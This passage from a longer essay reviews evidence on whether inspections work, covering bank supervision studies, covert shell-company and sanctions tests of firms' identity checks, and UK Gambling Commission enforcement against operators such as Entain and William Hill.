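These effects are small. Moving 1,000 examinations on site would produce about 27 more one-grade departures from the prediction. When examiners are both on site and nearby, the gap grows by about 0.07 of a grade, a third of the average gap. On-site work made the most difference at privately held companies, where outsiders have no share price or analysts' reports to go on, and hardly any at publicly traded ones.

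A gap also doesn't prove insight, because an examiner who judged banks at random would depart from the prediction more often than a careful one. Tomy points out that the gap mixes private information with random noise and anything the prediction model left out. Beyhaghi and colleagues reply, in effect, that noise would not cluster where examiners have the best access and the public knows least. This is a reasonable argument that some of the gap is information, but it doesn't show how much.

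The changes that followed at the companies are harder to interpret. After a rating one grade tougher than predicted, a company's assets were about 5.9% lower the following year, and its equity rose by 0.3 percentage points as a share of assets. This shows that companies respond to tough grades, whether or not the grades are right.

After examiners gave a company a rating one grade more lenient than predicted, its bad loans as a share of assets rose by 0.1 percentage points, compared with an average of 1.3%. If the examiners had been lenient because they had private good news, bad loans should have fallen. So either some of the leniency was a mistake, or the companies became less careful after receiving it.

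### Strictness varies with the examiner and the year

Some examiners are tougher than others. Beyhaghi and colleagues found that an examiner who graded other companies one grade more harshly than predicted would grade the next one about a quarter of a grade more harshly. They found no sign that supervisors assigned tougher examiners to weaker companies.

Supervisors' strictness also changes over time. During the 2007–2009 financial crisis, ratings were on average 0.28 of a grade more lenient than predicted. By 2014, after Congress had tightened the law, they were 0.08 of a grade stricter than predicted. They became lenient again in the years before the bank failures of 2023. Supervisors are lenient while risks build up and become strict after the losses have occurred, a pattern economists call procyclical.

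The swing from the crisis to 2014 was 0.36 of a grade, about 13 times the effect of examining on site. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because one measures the direction of the gap and the other its size. Still, when a bank was examined seems to affect its grade far more than whether the examiner visited.

Some of the crisis figure may reflect examiners' delay rather than their indulgence. Accounts deteriorated very quickly in those years, and examiners who visited once a year would have been slow to catch up. The prediction model also assumes the same relationship between accounts and ratings in good years and bad. Beyhaghi and colleagues found that the effect of distance was stable over time, but that does not show that the model's predictions were equally fair in 2006 and 2009.

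Procyclical grading makes it hard to judge an industry by its pass rate. A regulator who saw very few poor ratings in 2006 could have concluded that banks were unusually safe. Strict grading after a crisis also discourages lending when borrowers most need credit.

### A district that lost its supervisors

Supervisors pay more attention to troubled banks, so simply comparing banks that receive more and less supervision would make supervision look harmful. To measure its effects, researchers need cases where the amount of supervision varied for reasons unrelated to the banks.

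*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2017) uses a natural experiment in the savings-and-loan industry. Savings-and-loan associations, or thrifts, took deposits and traditionally made home loans. In the early 1980s Congress gave them more freedom to invest in commercial property and development, which were riskier. Twelve regional offices supervised them, and in September 1983 the office for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas, mainly for better transport links.

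Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned rather than move, and most of the other 11 were clerical staff. This left two field supervisors to oversee nearly 500 thrifts. The number of examinations also fell. Supervision stayed thin until early 1986, when ten other districts agreed to lend 250 staff for an intensive six-week effort.

Kandrac and Schlusche compared federally chartered thrifts in this district with those elsewhere, which had the same rules but had kept their supervisors. Before the move, risky property investments followed the same trend in both groups. Afterwards, their share of assets rose about 5 percentage points more in the district than elsewhere, or about 3.5 points more once the researchers adjusted for local conditions and differences between thrifts. That share had been only about 7.5% at the start of the study. By the end of 1985 the gap exceeded 7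 points, and it stopped growing once the borrowed staff arrived.

The average thrift's capital was then only about 3.5% of its assets, so modest losses on the extra loans could wipe it out. As a result, more of the district's thrifts failed, and the failures cost the deposit insurer more.

Kandrac and Schlusche found no similar pattern among the district's commercial banks, which lent in the same economy under a different supervisor. This is evidence against the obvious alternative explanation, the Texas oil bust of the same decade. They also got similar results when they matched each of the district's 167 federally chartered thrifts with a comparable thrift elsewhere.

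The thrift system was unusual in dividing inspection between examiners and supervisors. Examiners checked the books for technical compliance and had no authority to value loans or ask for corrections. Supervisors visited thrifts, judged their loans and managers, and pressed their boards to fix problems. Because of the move, almost all the supervisors left at once, while the examiners left more slowly. The number of examinations also fell, so the study can't separate the effect of losing the supervisors' judgement from the effect of having fewer examinations.

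It is also an extreme case. It compares ordinary supervision with almost none, at firms that had little of their own money to lose.

### Strict and lenient examiners at the same bank

Comparing strict with lenient supervision comes closer to the choice most regulators face. Federal and state examiners take turns examining many state-chartered banks, on a schedule set in advance. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi used this rotation to compare federal and state ratings of the same bank. They found that federal examiners were systematically tougher, perhaps because state officials worry more about local credit and jobs.

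Correia and colleagues used the same rotation to study the financial crisis. Banks whose last examination before the crisis was a state one were due for a federal one soon after Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. Beforehand, they had looked similar to banks due for a state examination. The early federal visit had lasting effects because overstretched supervisors kept returning to the banks they had already identified as troubled.

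| Outcome, 2008 to 2013 | Effect of an early federal examination | Average |
|---|---|---|
| CAMELS rating | 0.22 worse | 2.05 |
| Chance of public enforcement | 5.7 points higher | 18% |
| Chance of failure | 3.2 points higher | 3.4% |
| Time to failure, for banks that failed | 432 days shorter | 962 days |
| Cost to the deposit insurer, as a share of the failed bank's assets | 9 points lower | 22% |
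| Growth in total loans | 5.8 points lower | 14% |

Strict supervision made banks more likely to fail. Correia and colleagues think this was mostly supervision working as intended, since many of these banks were already insolvent and were gambling with insured deposits. The effect was about twice as large at banks in areas where house prices had fallen most. Strictly supervised banks also paid out less in dividends. The difference equaled 1.4% of their pre-crisis assets and left more money to absorb losses.

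The saving to the deposit insurer is the least certain of these results, because it comes from only 116 failures and is barely distinguishable from chance. Closing the banks sooner explains up to a third of the saving, by a rough calculation. Some of the rest may arise because strict supervisors closed banks that were already in better shape.

The lost lending was a cost, at least for a while. Part of it was probably lending to borrowers who could never have repaid, which lenient supervision lets banks continue. But business lending also fell, even though it had a lower default rate than property lending. Strictly supervised banks also cut about 3% of their branches and 2% of their staff. By 2018, lending did not clearly differ between the two groups.

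Tomy objects that the rotation shows that stricter supervision has effects, but not that supervision itself is effective. The Dallas case partly addresses this objection, though it covers different firms in a different decade. Neither study identifies the right level of strictness, and Correia and colleagues say they can't tell whether American supervisors close too many banks or too few. Their experiment also excludes banks with more than $10 billion in assets.

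### Extra attention and surprise visits

Supervision doesn't always reduce lending. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), used the fact that the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district get extra attention from supervisors. A bank can therefore get more supervision than a similar bank elsewhere just because its neighbours are smaller. According to Correia and colleagues' summary, banks that got more attention held less risky loans and suffered less in industry downturns, but did not grow more slowly or earn less.

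These banks were not operating in a crisis, which may explain the difference. A supervisor who spots a weak loan portfolio early can ask for gradual changes. By 2009, however, the losses had happened, and the remaining question was who would admit them.

Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues (2021) studied surprise inspections of Italian banks. After an inspection, banks were more likely to reclassify loans as non-performing, meaning that the borrower had stopped paying or probably would. American banks, by contrast, know when examiners are coming, and their corrections begin to rise slightly two months beforehand. A surprise visit gives an inspector a better view of how a bank classifies its loans when it doesn't expect an inspection.

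Research in Portugal found that on-site inspections made banks less willing to refinance "zombie" firms, which survive only because their lenders keep extending credit. A study of credit records from several European countries found that supervision reduced lending to risky firms but increased it to firms with no overdue loans. Where inspections shift lending in this way, judging them by the fall in total lending overstates the harm they do.

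### Does checking management add anything?

None of these studies isolates the effect of inspecting controls, because officials may revalue loans, object to a dividend and review the risk committee in a single examination. Correia and colleagues' results seem to come largely from the scrutiny of loans and capital. Banks admitted losses, their reported equity fell, and supervisors gained the legal grounds to act. All of this could happen without the examiner learning whether the bank's controls were any good.

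The composite rating can't show whether poor management predicts failure independently of a bank's finances, because it combines the two by definition. A better test would be whether, among banks with the same scores for capital, assets, earnings and liquidity, those with a worse management score failed more often. Tomy asked Correia and colleagues which components predict failure best. They had plotted all six and found that all worsened as failure approached, with capital, asset quality and earnings deteriorating most often, but they did not test how well the management score alone predicts failure. Beyhaghi and colleagues analysed only the composite, although risk management has its own score in the system they studied.

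Even a separate test of management scores would be open to dispute, because an examiner who has just found many bad loans will probably mark down the managers who made them. A poor score may therefore record losses instead of predicting them. In a review of why banks fail, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) report that examiners' post-mortems emphasise poor assets and insolvency. Better controls might have prevented those bad loans, but a post-mortem can't establish that without comparing the failed bank with similar banks that had better controls.

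The closest evidence from banking research on inspecting controls is *The Death of a Regulator* (2024), in which Granja and Leuz studied thrifts whose supervisor the government had abolished. The new supervisors prompted the thrifts to correct weaknesses in management and lending practices, and the thrifts then lent more. This gives some support to the view that supervisors can improve how a firm runs itself. But the new supervisors also checked the thrifts' finances, so the effects may not have come from inspecting controls alone.

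Pollution control offers a clearer test. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), Lori Bennear tracked about 31,000 manufacturing plants over time, comparing those in 14 US states that required plants to plan how they would prevent pollution with those elsewhere. The 87% fall in Massachusetts emissions was reported without such a comparison. Releases of toxic chemicals fell by roughly 30% more at plants that had to plan, and those plants were also more likely to change their production to create less waste. The effect faded after about six years, perhaps because the plants had by then completed the cheap improvements.

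The plants reported their own releases, and Bennear counted pounds of chemicals rather than harm to health. Many of the improvements probably also saved the plants money, whereas a bank that gives up risky loans may lose its most profitable business. Her study still shows that a requirement aimed only at management can reduce something close to the harm. It shows less about inspection, because it measures the effect of having to write a plan, not of having an official check it.

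## What covert tests of firms show

Unlike a bank examination, a covert test looks at a single control. An investigator poses as a customer, asks for something the firm should check or refuse, and records what the firm does. This tests directly whether the control works in practice, without relying on the firm's files, and staff can't prepare for it as they can for an announced inspection.

### Shopping for an anonymous company

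A shell company is a legal entity with no real business. Anyone can set one up online in a few days, usually for no more than a few thousand dollars, and it can hold a bank account or own a house. Most shell companies serve legal purposes, but one whose owner nobody can trace is very useful for laundering money. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international AML standards, therefore requires countries to make sure the authorities can find the real owner. Whether they can depends largely on whether the firm that sells the company asks the buyer for proof of identity.

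In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether these firms ask customers for proof of identity. In 2010 and 2011 they sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries. Each email came from one of 21 invented consultants, who wanted a company for reasons such as lower taxes and confidentiality. Most of the emails also asked what identity documents the firm would need. The researchers counted a reply as fully compliant only if the firm asked for a certified copy of an official photo document, such as a passport.

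The researchers varied how risky the customer looked. In the low-risk emails, he came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or Australia. In others, he came from a country with a reputation for corruption, such as Uzbekistan, and advised on government procurement. In a third set, he was a citizen of a country such as Lebanon or Yemen and worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities, which international guidelines treat as a warning sign of terrorist financing. They assigned the emails to firms at random, so any difference in the replies beyond chance must come from the emails.

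Of the firms that replied, 48% failed to ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for none at all. Outside a separate American sample, the results were as follows:

| Result, as a share of emails sent | Low-risk customer | Corruption risk | Terrorism risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer with no identification | 8.7% | 8.9% | 5.4% |
| Offer with some identification | 16.5% | 14.0% | 11.1% |
| Offer with certified identification | 18.9% | 15.2% | 15.3% |
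| Refusal | 11.1% | 8.4% | 10.1% |
| No reply | 44.9% | 53.6% | 58.1% |

Firms offered an anonymous company to the apparently corrupt customer as often as to the Norwegian. They were more careful with the possible terrorist, but about one email in 18 still produced an offer.

Firms asked the riskier customers for certified identification less often, which Findley and colleagues find especially worrying. But most of the drop in the table comes from firms not replying, which suggests a milder reading. Among firms that replied, 34% asked the low-risk customer for certified documents, compared with 33% for the corruption risk and 37% for the terrorism risk. These firms seem to have asked for much the same documents whoever wrote to them. This still breaks the "risk-based approach" central to the international rules, under which riskier customers should get more scrutiny.

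Silence is hard to interpret, because a firm may ignore a suspicious customer on purpose or may never answer foreigners. The researchers later sent a harmless enquiry to the firms that had not replied, and more than 90% ignored that too, so most of the silence had nothing to do with risk. But firms ignored the two risky customers more often, by about 9 and 13 percentage points. That difference must be a reaction to those customers, so some firms were screening customers by not answering.

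Telling firms about the FATF rule made no clear difference to how many offered anonymous companies. But among American firms, offers without identification fell from 11.1% of emails to 7.6% when the email mentioned enforcement by the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority. When the customer offered to pay extra for confidentiality, the share of firms asking for certified identification fell from 18.9% to 14.2%.

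### Strict rules and lax firms

Firms in tax havens complied better with identification rules than firms in the rich countries that criticise them. On average, a customer would have to approach about 25 firms in tax havens to get an anonymous company, compared with 12 in developing countries and eight in rich ones. Only ten of the 1,722 firms in the American sample asked for certified identification, and 42% of those that replied asked for no identification at all. *Anonymous shell companies*, by Allred, Findley and colleagues, also found that firms in rich countries complied less.

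The rankings of individual countries are less reliable, because the researchers sent as few as 25 emails to some countries. In eight countries, including Jersey and the Cayman Islands, no firm offered an anonymous company. But by the same arithmetic as for a developer's clean record, if 25 emails produce no such offer, the true rate could still be 11%, which is higher than the average outside the American sample.

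Governments and international bodies have mostly judged AML regimes by reading their laws. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) tested how well those laws predict behaviour. It scored each jurisdiction's written rules on financial secrecy and money laundering, then compared the scores with the results of the shell-company test. Firms in places with stricter rules behaved better, but the scores explained only 17% of the variation. With just 22 jurisdictions, a link that weak could be chance. The United States did much worse than its written rules suggest, and Britain did somewhat worse, particularly compared with its offshore territories.

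The team repeated the test in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 emails. Many countries had tightened their rules since the first round a decade earlier, and some had created public registers of company owners. The share of emails that produced an offer without identification rose from 8.7% to 10%, and the share of firms asking for certified identification fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. Refusals rose from 10.5% to 14.5%. The researchers approached a different pool of firms, so these changes may not be meaningful, but they give no sign that stricter rules made anonymous companies harder to buy. The registers may not have helped much because entries don't require proof, which allowed the British register to list an owner as Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven, without any check.

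### Testing banks without lying to them

Because lying to a bank in writing can be a crime, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021) set up real companies for their test of banks in *Behavioral Institutionalism*. Assistants wrote to the banks on the companies' behalf, using their own names. The revenue figures were also true, since they matched research projects the team had worked on. The researchers did not tell the banks that the enquiries were part of a study.

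The researchers wrote to about 5,000 banks, up to three times each, asking what it would take to open an account. They varied the risk mainly through the country where the company was registered. The low-risk companies were from Australia and New Zealand. The others included companies from the British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles (tax havens), Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh (corruption), and a trust and a half-formed company from Pakistan (terrorist financing). Some emails added a message, for example that the owner would not reveal his identity because secrecy was essential.

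The banks sent 3,532 replies to 15,563 emails, a rate of 22.7%. About three-quarters of the banks had ignored a harmless enquiry before the experiment. The researchers tried to telephone 95 of those banks and could not reach most of them at their published numbers.

Banks refused more often when the email demanded secrecy or came from Pakistan, and they made fewer offers of any kind. The other risk signals made little difference, except that banks replied less often. Banks also treated a company with $30 million in revenue no better than one with $500,000, so greed does not obviously explain their indifference to risk. Before publishing any results, the researchers asked 116 scholars to predict them, and the scholars expected much larger effects.

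The conference draft called banks "remarkably insensitive to risk". The abstract of the final article, which appears with Findley, Nielson and Sharman's replication data, calls them "moderately responsive" and reports small effects. *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) suggests that banks may fall into routines that leave little room to distinguish between customers.

One detail supports that explanation. About a third of the replies that asked for identity documents would have accepted the representative's instead of those of the company's real owner. A bank that did this would have a passport copy in every file and would pass an inspection that checked only for copies, even though it did not know whose money it was holding.

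The results are less damning than they may look. A bank is right to refuse a customer who openly won't say who owns the company, even if it decides without a careful assessment. The emails also covered only the opening enquiry. A bank could ask everyone for the same documents at that stage and look harder at a risky company once it formally applied. *A Field Experiment on Regulatory Compliance in the Finance Industry* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2020) describes plans to go further by opening accounts, moving money between them and sending a former investigator of white-collar crime to make enquiries in person.

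### The same law before and after an invasion

A later experiment used the names of people whom firms had a specific legal duty to turn away. For *Testing the Effectiveness of Targeted Financial Sanctions on Russia*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2022) wrote to company-formation firms, law firms and accountants under the names of six Russian officials on Western sanctions lists, changing only the middle initial. Every result on the first page of a Google search for each name mentioned the sanctions or the case behind them.

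In countries with the relevant sanctions laws, 4.2% of emails sent under sanctioned names in 2019 and 2020 produced an offer without proper identification, compared with 4.1% of emails sent under innocuous names. Only 236 emails carried sanctioned names, so their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 8%. But if firms were screening for these names, the difference should have been large.

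The researchers repeated the experiment in May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The relevant law had not changed, but firms were far less likely to reply to the sanctioned names than to the innocuous ones. In 2020, a sanctioned official would have needed to send an average of 14 emails to get an anonymous company. UT Austin News' *Sanctions Against Russians Twice as Effective Since Ukraine Invasion* (2023) reports that this number had doubled. Firms in countries without such laws also became warier, though by less, so the law seems to have mattered mainly once people were paying attention to it. The experiment shows how much a control's operation can change while its design stays the same.

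### Age checks and risky play

British gambling regulators use covert tests mainly to see whether operators check customers' ages. A person under 18 tries to gamble, and an observer records whether anyone asks for proof of age. The Gambling Act 2005 lets enforcement officers use young people in this way without anyone committing an offence. The Gambling Commission and local councils run tests, and licence rules require operators to test their own premises. A failed test can lead to a warning, a repeat visit or a review of the premises' licence.

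Age checks suit covert testing because the right answer is clear and staff have to act on the spot. An online casino's checks on risky play are much harder to test this way. To find out whether Daniel's casino responds to its £2,000 trigger, an investigator would have to open an account, pass the identity check and lose more than £2,000 within thirty days. The test account that the Gambling Commission may request before an inspection doesn't solve this, because the casino knows whose account it is.

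Cost alone doesn't rule out such tests. Investigators using 60 accounts, three at each of 20 casinos, would lose a little over £120,000 in total, about 5% of the average cost of a skilled person review at a bank. The tests would show whether the casino called, how long it took and what the employee said, but not whether the call helps anyone, because the investigator doesn't have a gambling problem.

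### A test at the front door

Most covert tests examine how a firm treats a stranger. They reveal little about how it treats a long-standing customer whose behaviour has started to change, or one whom the sales team wants to keep. A bank's transaction monitoring is also hard to test this way, because the tester would first have to become a customer and then move money in a suspicious pattern. Covert tests work best on controls that must respond to a single request, such as an AI model's safeguards against helping with a dangerous task.

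A handful of tests also gives better evidence about an industry than about any one firm. If a firm offers anonymous companies to one customer in five, two tests will miss the problem 64% of the time, and ten will still miss it 11% of the time. A regulator that wants to penalise a particular firm therefore has to test it repeatedly, and each test gives the firm another chance to spot the tester. Findley and colleagues waited at least three months between approaches to the same firm for this reason.

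Even a large improvement in compliance may do little to stop a determined criminal, who needs only one careless firm. Suppose he sends 50 emails and each has the same independent chance of success. At the tax havens' rate of one in 25, he has about an 87% chance of at least one anonymous offer. At the rich countries' rate of one in eight, which is about three times as high, the chance is over 99%. Criminals may simply go elsewhere when firms turn them away, so researchers would have to measure what they do next to learn whether identity checks reduce laundering.

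### Deception and its limits

Covert tests waste firms' time and involve at least some concealment. Findley and colleagues estimate that answering one of their shell-company emails took three to five minutes, or very roughly 200 hours in total. They argue that taking up this time is justified because there is no other way to get the information, since a firm that breaks the rules is unlikely to admit it in a survey. An ethics board approved the shell-company study. The researchers did not buy any companies, because signing the papers under a false name would have been a crime. In the sanctions experiment they avoided banks, since impersonating someone to a bank is an offence in the countries concerned.

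They also destroyed or removed the firms' names so that nobody could punish the firms for their replies. A regulator would usually want to keep the names, and would then have to treat firms fairly enough for the results to withstand a challenge. The plain emails would be easier to defend than those offering extra money for secrecy, because a firm could argue that the regulator tempted it into a breach it would not otherwise have committed.

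## What the UK gambling record shows

Covert tests rarely cover months of a customer's gambling, so the Gambling Commission learns how operators treat someone like Daniel mainly by reading the operators' files and questioning their staff. Its published results and penalties show fairly well which controls fail, but they are much weaker evidence of whether gamblers come to less harm.

### The duties an inspector checks

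Most of the cases below concern two rules. Licence condition 12.1.1, on money laundering, requires an operator to assess how criminals might use its business, and to review that assessment every year and whenever something important changes, such as the payment methods it accepts. The operator must have policies and controls that match the risks it identifies, carry them out effectively, keep them under review and take account of what the Commission publishes.

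Casinos, including online ones, have further duties under the Money Laundering Regulations 2017. The Gambling Commission's *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing casework trends* (2025) explains that a casino must judge how risky each customer is from the start of the relationship, check riskier customers more closely and record its reasons at the time. Other operators, such as bookmakers, have no such duties under the regulations, but their employees can still face prosecution if they become involved in laundering and do not report it.

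Social responsibility code 3.4.3 deals with online customers who may be coming to harm. An operator must monitor customers from the day they open an account, looking at signs such as how much they spend, how their spending changes and how long they play. It must act promptly when it sees a problem and respond automatically to the strongest signs. It must then check whether contacting a customer changed that customer's behaviour, and whether its approach as a whole works.

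Condition 12.1.1 covers the design and operation of an operator's controls. It does not require proof that they keep criminal money out, which the operator could hardly measure. Code 3.4.3 does require evidence that an operator's measures have an effect. Daniel's casino could comply by choosing at random which flagged customers get a phone call and which get an email, then comparing the two groups' deposits over the next three months.

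### Who gets assessed, and how many fail

The Gambling Commission's *Licensee compliance with crime prevention requirements* states that its results can't represent the whole industry, because the Commission visits the operators where it thinks consumers face the greatest risk. The results also count licensed activities rather than companies, so one failing at a company with several licences may appear more than once.

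The Gambling Commission's *Annual report and accounts 2024 to 2025* gives percentages without a total, but they fit 71 full assessments exactly. On that basis the results were:

| Area assessed, 2024–25 | Good | Satisfactory | Improvement required | Significant failings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection | 24 | 28 | 5 | 14 |
| Fair and open gambling | 52 | 14 | 2 | 3 |
| Crime prevention | 26 | 28 | 4 | 13 |

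So about one assessment in five found significant failings in consumer protection, and nearly as many did in crime prevention.

The Gambling Commission counted 2,179 licensed operators in November 2025. At 71 full assessments a year, an average operator would wait about 30 years for one, although the big online companies can expect to see inspectors much more often. The Commission also recorded more than 9,700 "compliance activities" in 2024–25, up from about 4,200 the year before. Full assessments made up less than 1% of the 2024–25 total.

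The Gambling Commission is likely to give operators a worse assessment if they keep poor records, but its own records make it hard to tell how the number of assessments has changed. It refused a request for the yearly totals since 2015 on grounds of cost, because staff would have had to go through the records one by one.

The results improved quickly during the year. Inspectors found significant failings in crime prevention in 7 of 17 assessments between April and June 2024, but in only 1 of 26 between January and March 2025. In the following quarter, they rated crime prevention good in 16 of 21 assessments. Operators may have raised their standards, or the Commission may have visited the worst ones first. The Commission used a different scale before 2024, so there is no earlier baseline to help determine which explanation is right.

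Gambling Commission figures for 2025–26 show how fragile such trends are. The percentages for fair and open gambling are consistent with a total of 66 assessments. The share rated good rose from 73% to 80%, but the number with significant failings rose from three to six.

Operators that fail an inspection usually pass the reassessment. Every operator that went into special measures in 2024–25 was compliant by its reassessment, as were 89% of those that received an improvement notice. These operators knew which faults the inspectors would check, so their success is good evidence that firms can fix an identified fault within months, but weaker evidence about faults the inspectors hadn't pointed out.

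### Entain and William Hill

The two largest penalties came within eight months of each other. SBC News' *Gambling Commission sounds money laundering 'wake up call' to UK operators* describes both as records: £17 million for Entain, which owns Ladbrokes and Coral, in 2022, and £19.2 million for William Hill in 2023. The Commission found that both companies had failed to guard against money laundering and to protect customers.

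Coral, an Entain brand, blocked the account of a customer who had spent £60,000 in a year without showing where the money came from. The customer immediately opened an account at Ladbrokes, another Entain brand, and deposited £30,000 in a day. Coral's control worked as intended, but its design was flawed because Entain had not built it to cover Ladbrokes.

Other Entain failures look more like poor operation than poor design. One customer deposited £742,000 in 14 months without adequate checks on the source of the money. Another deposited about £231,000 over 18 months and often gambled through the night, but staff contacted that customer only once, by online chat. Entain had procedures for both situations. However, a design fault, such as a trigger set far too high, could produce the same failures. To tell the two apart, an inspector needs to know whether the system raised an alert that nobody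 acted on or never raised one.

William Hill's clearest design failure was that its controls ignored very fast spending until a customer had been with the company for some time. One person opened an account and spent £23,000 in 20 minutes without any check. The group also let 331 people who had excluded themselves from its sister site, Mr Green, gamble at William Hill. Entain had the same problem of disconnected brands.

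At least one control clearly failed in operation. Operators must wait 24 hours before granting a customer's request for more credit, to give the customer time to reconsider, but William Hill immediately raised one customer's limit from £70,000 to £100,000.

Both cases appear to have started with the Commission's own compliance assessments rather than with complaints or a police investigation. That supports the use of inspection, especially sampling customer accounts, since nobody could have found these failures by reading policies. But the inspections took place after the customers had lost the money. The Commission's announcements also describe individual accounts and give no failure rate, so they don't establish whether these customers were typical.

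Entain blamed older systems that had not kept up with the regulator's expectations, and it stressed that the Commission had found no evidence of criminal money in its business. The second point is fair and shows the limits of the record, since an operator can breach condition 12.1.1 by lacking a required check even if no money is laundered. William Hill's new owner, 888, said the failings dated from before it bought the company.

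### A smaller case, and the problem of repeats

In May 2025 the Commission fined Spreadex, a betting company, £2.02 million for failures in preventing money laundering and protecting customers between September 2022 and November 2023. CMS's *Gambling operators hit by flurry of Gambling Commission regulatory action* reports that the fine followed a review of the company's licence, and that Spreadex must also pass an outside audit of whether it carries out its policies. The audit requirement suggests that the Commission was at least as worried about whether Spreadex carried out its policies as about how they were designed.

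Another recent case mainly concerns the design of an operator's controls. The Commission found that between September 2024 and August 2025 Octopus Game Limited relied too heavily on financial triggers to spot money laundering, and that its process for investigating riskier customers lacked detail. Staff who followed these procedures perfectly would still have missed suspicious customers who spent too little to set off a trigger.

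Spreadex had already paid £1.36 million in 2022 for the same two kinds of failure. Entain's Ladbrokes Coral business had paid £5.9 million in 2019, and William Hill £6.2 million in 2018. One could read these repeats as proof that the Commission catches offenders or that its penalties don't deter them.

I think the repeat penalties are evidence that the Commission was watching these companies, because it had to catch each of them more than once. They are also evidence that the earlier penalty was not enough for these companies, although the rules became stricter in the meantime. They are not evidence about firms that reformed after a single penalty, or about firms that reformed after reading about somebody else's fine and so never appeared in the enforcement record.

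The fines may be too small to deter operators from breaking the rules. If an operator earns an extra £10 million a year from customers whose gambling better controls would slow, and the Commission catches it once every four years, any penalty below £40 million leaves it better off breaking the rules. Entain's £17 million penalty was about 0.4% of its worldwide revenue for 2022.

Losing a licence is a far bigger threat. The Commission warned Entain that it could lose its licence if it committed another serious breach, and said it had seriously considered suspending William Hill's. It does suspend smaller companies' licences, as it did with BresBet and Bet St George in 2026. Managers of a company with thousands of betting shops might reasonably doubt that the Commission would suspend theirs.

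Penalties have since fallen. Operators paid more than £60 million in 2022–23, the year of the Entain and William Hill cases. SBC News' *UKGC ups budget to deliver key evidence and data projects* (2026) reports totals of £7.2 million for 2023–24 and £4.2 million, from 24 operators, for 2024–25. The Commission calls the latest fall a potentially positive sign. It may be right, though a few large cases dominate the total, and penalties would also fall if operators had learned what inspectors look for. Cases have continued, with QuinnBet agreeing in August 2026 to pay £609,104 for failures of the same two kinds.

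### Policies that nobody follows

In October 2025 the Commission published two casework bulletins, one for casinos and one for other operators, describing the AML failings its staff kept finding. The bulletins are useful because they cover ordinary failings as well as spectacular ones, but they don't give the number of operators with each failing.

Several of the faults are in the design of the controls. Some operators wrote a risk assessment and then wrote policies that ignored it. Others did not assess customers until their spending reached a set amount, even when there were other warning signs from the first day, and some set that amount far too high. The £2,000 trigger at Daniel's casino had the same weakness, although it was meant to detect harm rather than crime.

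Some operators had consultants or AI systems write their policies. The Commission found incorrect information in some of these documents, and some operators did not know what was in their own policies. An inspector who read only the documents might have given some of these operators a good mark, but interviewing the managers would quickly expose the problem.

Other faults were in how staff carried out the controls. They collected bank statements but overlooked large deposits from third parties, or outgoings higher than the customer's income, so the statements were on file even though the checks had failed. Operators also failed to record the outcomes of customer reviews. The Gambling Commission's *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing other operators (non-casinos) casework trends* (2025) adds that some employees had no training in what to do if they suspected money laundering.

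John Pierce, the Commission's director of enforcement, told the industry in a June 2026 speech that senior executives had sometimes been surprised to learn how their own staff carried out a policy (Pierce, 2026, *GAMLG Annual Conference*). He also thought that compliance had improved and that the failings reaching his team had generally become less extreme. SBC News reported the speech as a warning that standards were slipping, which is nearly the opposite of his overall judgement. Without failure rates, readers have little except Pierce's impression to judge by.

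### Monitoring tools that operators did not understand

Many operators now use algorithms to watch for money laundering. A typical tool gives points for warning signs in a customer's profile and behaviour, adds them up and refers customers with high scores to an employee. The Commission found that some operators did not fully understand how their own tools worked.

Some tools did not score customers until they had reached a certain level of activity, so a new customer could move a lot of money before the tool scored them. William Hill's controls had the same gap before its 2023 penalty. In other cases, the settings kept high-risk signs from reaching a person. Sometimes staff received an alert but couldn't see why it had been raised, so they didn't know what to investigate.

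A subtler fault affects tools that learn from past suspicious activity reports. Suppose 100 criminals used a casino last year. Staff noticed and reported only 60 of them, all of whom used many different bank cards. The other 40 received money from strangers' accounts. A model trained to predict reports will learn to look for many cards. It could score perfectly when tested against the casino's old reports and still miss every customer like the other 40.

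The Commission's inspectors now ask which signs a tool scores, how it weights them and why, and at what score a person steps in. They also ask how the operator knows the tool works. Then they pick particular customers and check what the tool did with them. This last step is the most informative because it doesn't depend on anyone's explanation of the software, but it works only for risks the inspector can recognise in a file. To find customers whom both the tool and the staff overlooked, the inspector would have to include some accounts that never raised an alert.

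In his June speech, Pierce said that the Commission had no objection in principle to AI tools but that "too often they simply aren't delivering". He told operators to make sure a tool works before they launch it. He spoke eight months after the bulletins came out, though he may have had some of the same cases in mind. He gave no figures, so we cannot tell whether these tools do worse than the employees and simple thresholds they replaced.

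### What the auditors could not find

In February 2020 the National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, reported on how well the Gambling Commission protected vulnerable gamblers. It put the number of problem gamblers in Great Britain at about 395,000. The Commission had a budget of £19 million to oversee an industry that took £11.3 billion a year from customers after paying out winnings.

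The auditors found that the Commission could describe its work but could not show how this affected gambling harm. It had increased its penalties without good evidence of how they changed operators' behaviour. Its main measure of success was the national rate of problem gambling, which rises and falls for many reasons besides regulation. A few months later, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee was harsher, criticising the Commission and its sponsoring department for understanding too little about the harm and having no measurable targets for reducing it.

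The Commission may still have been effective, because the evidence in 2020 could have been the same whether its inspections had prevented a great deal of harm or none.

The Gambling Commission has since tried to improve its measurements. Its *Impact Metrics* has one indicator for the incidence and severity of harm and another for the industry's compliance, which at least avoids using one as a stand-in for the other. The Commission admits that it can't yet get usable data on every outcome it wants to measure. It has also been working with volunteer operators on a regular feed of data about how customers gamble, which it hopes to use to evaluate new policies.

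### Football Index

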